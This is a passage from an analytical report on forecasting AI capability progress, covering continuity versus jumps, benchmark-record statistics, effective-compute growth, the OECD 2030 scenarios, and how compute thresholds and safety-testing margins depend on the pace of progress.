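Abilities could also jump if someone other than the developer found a much better way to use a model that is already on sale. Users would then suddenly gain new abilities, without any safety tests or any change in the developer's inputs.

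### The exception for paradigm shifts

Shah and his co-authors say they would have to reconsider their whole approach if a new paradigm replaced the current one. But they define the current paradigm very broadly, to include any approach that relies on large amounts of compute and data, on learning and search, and on algorithms that use those resources more efficiently. As examples of a different paradigm, they give systems that hardly learn and computer emulations of human brains. A successor to the transformer would therefore probably still fall under the continuity assumption. They consider a large jump from such a technique unlikely but do not rule it out.

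A new paradigm seems unlikely to take over soon. Companies have built their chips and trained their staff for the current one, investors have little reason to fund alternatives while it keeps improving, and no mature rival exists. But rising costs could make cheaper alternatives more attractive.

These are better reasons to expect alternatives to stay neglected than to expect them to fail. In the two-region example, neglect made a jump possible. The reasons are more persuasive for forecasts of the next few years, because a neglected approach would also need time to catch up.

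### Approximate continuity in 2026

Broad scores in 2026 mostly fit the assumption. The best reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose in a nearly straight line until September, without a large jump. Progress at Anthropic sped up, and OpenAI's pre-training loss began falling about seven times as fast, but the assumption allows for progress to speed up.

It is harder to judge whether progress stayed smooth relative to inputs. Nobody has measured the research effort of Anthropic's AI systems separately from the progress it is supposed to explain, and OpenAI has not published the compute behind its loss figures.

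Mathematics is harder to reconcile with the assumption, because OpenAI's models suddenly began to produce important results there. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about when a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow breaks down, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. The change was mostly confined to one subject. A proof is either complete or not, so gradual improvement could also have led to a burst of results. Without success rates for all attempted problems, outsiders cannot tell whether the models went from incapable to reliable.

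Forecasters also underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a survey on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems. Experts gave AI an even chance of solving 55% of its undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set of the collection's hardest problems, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Progress that rises smoothly with inputs can still surprise experts who misjudge how fast the inputs will grow or what those inputs will produce.

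A better test would require developers to publish a model's planned compute and expected scores before training it. Outsiders could then check whether the model's actual scores were surprising given the compute used.

### Adding jumps to a trend

Even a forecaster who expects roughly continuous progress should allow for jumps on individual benchmarks. Erdil and Sevilla estimated that about one record in fifty is a gain roughly seven times as large as expected. If a benchmark has six new records a year, the chance of at least one such gain among the 12 records in two years is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%. That gain would put the benchmark a little over a year ahead of its trend.

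The chance falls to 11% if one record in a hundred is that large, and rises to 39% if one in 25 is. The data end in November 2021, before reasoning models and before companies began testing each new general model on dozens of benchmarks at once, so the true rate could now be higher or lower.

The calculation also assumes that records are independent, but a new method can bring several large gains in a row. Suppose a new method has just reached one benchmark in five. If each record has an 8% chance of being very large on those benchmarks and a 0.5% chance on the others, the average chance is still one in fifty.

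| Very large gains in 12 records | Independent records, all at 2% | Mixed benchmarks, average 2% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 22% | 17% |
| Two or more | 2% | 5% |

A forecaster who knew that the new method had reached a particular benchmark would put the chance of at least one large gain there at 63%. Signs of a productive new region are therefore useful, even if they only slightly improve the guess about which group a benchmark is in.

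A jump on one benchmark is not a jump in general capability. Suppose an index gives 20 tests equal weight. If one test gains 7.4 times as much as usual and the others gain the usual amount, the index gains only 32% more than usual. A jump in general capability requires many tests to improve unexpectedly at once, and how often that happens cannot be inferred from the estimate for single benchmarks.

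The possibility of large gains should raise the central forecast too, because someone who extends the median gain will usually predict too little progress. In Erdil and Sevilla's model, the average gain is about 1.65 times the median because a few large gains pull it up. Suppose a benchmark has an error rate of 10% and a median gain of 0.1 units of log-odds per record. Ignoring the gradual shrinkage, 12 median gains would lower the error rate to 3.2%, while 12 average gains would lower it to 1.5%.

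Erdil and Sevilla built a fuller forecast for video-game records by simulating many possible futures, using past records to predict both the wait for each new record and its size. The average error eight weeks ahead was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change. They used at least 15 records for each game, more than any of their machine-learning benchmarks had.

Over several years, a lasting change of pace matters more than a single jump. In the Epoch index, the line for reasoning models started 4.7 points above the older line and rose 8 points a year faster. After three years at those rates, the gap would be 28.7 points, 24 of them from the faster pace. Erdil and Sevilla's model leaves out such trend breaks, so forecasters have to use their own judgement to account for them.

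A forecaster can give each possibility a probability. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, a 20% chance that the pace halves and a 20% chance that it doubles. Her average forecast for two years is a rise of about 31 points, only slightly more than the 28 points expected if the current pace continues. But the possible rises are 14, 28 and 56 points, and a plan based on the average could fail badly if the pace doubles.

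The weights given to the two patterns are largely guesswork. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that as much progress as occurred from 2018 to 2024 could happen within two years. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among skilled general forecasters.

### How published forecasts treat unknown methods

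Published forecasts must assume something about methods that nobody has invented yet. An extrapolation assumes that these methods will help about as much as past inventions did. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth in hardware performance per dollar (1.5-fold), investment (2.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (threefold) to get about 11-fold growth in *effective compute*. They round this down to tenfold a year, which compounds to a factor of ten billion over a decade.

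The algorithmic part of growth in effective compute is the most relevant to unknown methods, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at two to six times a year. Compounded over ten years, the ends of that range differ by a factor of about 59,000. Genewein and colleagues also warn that exponential growth in effective compute could bring either exponential growth in ability or only steady gains.

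Scenarios can include possibilities that a past trend does not. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed four scenarios for 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents a version of them developed using the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What happens to methods | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Existing approaches reach their limits | Passenger aircraft speed after 1960 |
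| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Scaling and some new algorithms bring smaller gains | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Refinements or new algorithms overcome current weaknesses | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or exceeds people at cognitive tasks | Major breakthroughs and AI-assisted research add to scaling | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

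The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes all four scenarios as plausible and gives no probabilities, so the set is hard to disprove. The scenarios also differ mainly in where AI stands in 2030, not how it got there. Steady progress and a three-year stall followed by a jump could end in the same scenario, though they would call for different preparations. None of the four depends on a new paradigm, since even the fastest relies on breakthroughs within existing ones.

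Genewein and colleagues treat paradigm shifts as a separate route by which AI might go from AGI to *superintelligence*, which they describe as more capable than large organisations of people. The other routes they consider are further scaling, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. The routes can operate together and speed each other up.

They distinguish paradigm shifts from *evolutions* of current methods, such as giving models a working memory or letting them keep learning after release. They expect some evolutions to be necessary for AGI, but consider predicting true paradigm shifts "near impossible". They count completely new architectures as paradigm shifts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* would count many of those as part of the current paradigm, so the same invention could be a paradigm shift in one Google DeepMind paper but not in the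 other.

Listing an unpredictable route to progress as a scenario keeps a forecaster from giving it no chance, but doesn't show how likely it is. For the next year, the most useful forecast is probably a trend with some allowance for jumps, because a new approach has little time to mature. Over a decade, the scenarios matter more. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, and asking how each would change under different policies.

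### Compute limits, warning time and safety margins

Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Steady refinement makes any fixed threshold outdated. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. A new method that made training 81 times as efficient would cause the same drop at once.

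The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that by 2030 developers could match a given ability with 10 to 100 times less compute if efficiency grows at the upper end of current estimates. This may be an underestimate, because that range corresponds to gains of about 1.8 to 3.2 times a year over four years, while sixfold yearly gains would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300.

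A constant-factor gain helps small and large developers alike, so it can let training runs below a regulatory threshold produce a dangerous ability. But a scale-dependent innovation helps most in the largest training runs, which the rules already cover.

Freezing the world's total computing power would slow progress without stopping it. If algorithms alone improved threefold each year, effective compute would grow tenfold in about two years instead of one. It might grow even more slowly if finding better algorithms requires ever larger experiments.

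Roughly continuous progress makes safety testing more manageable, because developers can test safeguards on current models, correct mistakes and prepare for the next few increases in scale rather than for arbitrarily powerful systems. They should schedule tests by inputs, such as effective compute, as well as by date. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles about every 3.6 months. If it began doubling twice as fast, more than three doublings would pass between six-monthly tests.

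How early a developer should start preparing for a dangerous ability depends on the pace of progress, the time between tests and the time needed to respond. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs nine months to build a safeguard. It should start when its models are a year of progress below the dangerous level, which is a margin of 14 points on the Epoch index at the recent pace. If the pace might double, the margin should be 28 points. Allowing for a jump as large as the one that came with reasoning models raises it to about 33. No single index score marks a real danger, but the same calculation works for tests of a particular dangerous ability.

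Wider margins cost more because developers must build safeguards earlier, sometimes for abilities that never appear. Shah and his co-authors think developers could not afford to protect against every possible jump if progress were completely unpredictable. Sarma and colleagues favour planning for difficult scenarios because the resulting tools often help in easier ones too. As a compromise, developers could prepare cheap, general measures for a large jump, such as the ability to restrict access to a model quickly, and wait to build expensive safeguards until a trend or an early sign justifies them.

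Jumps are still worth watching for when progress shows signs of saturation. If scaling slows, existing safeguards may last longer, but Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to look harder for new paradigms. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as follow trends. They also suggest events that should make planners reconsider, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders would struggle to verify the second without the laboratories' help.
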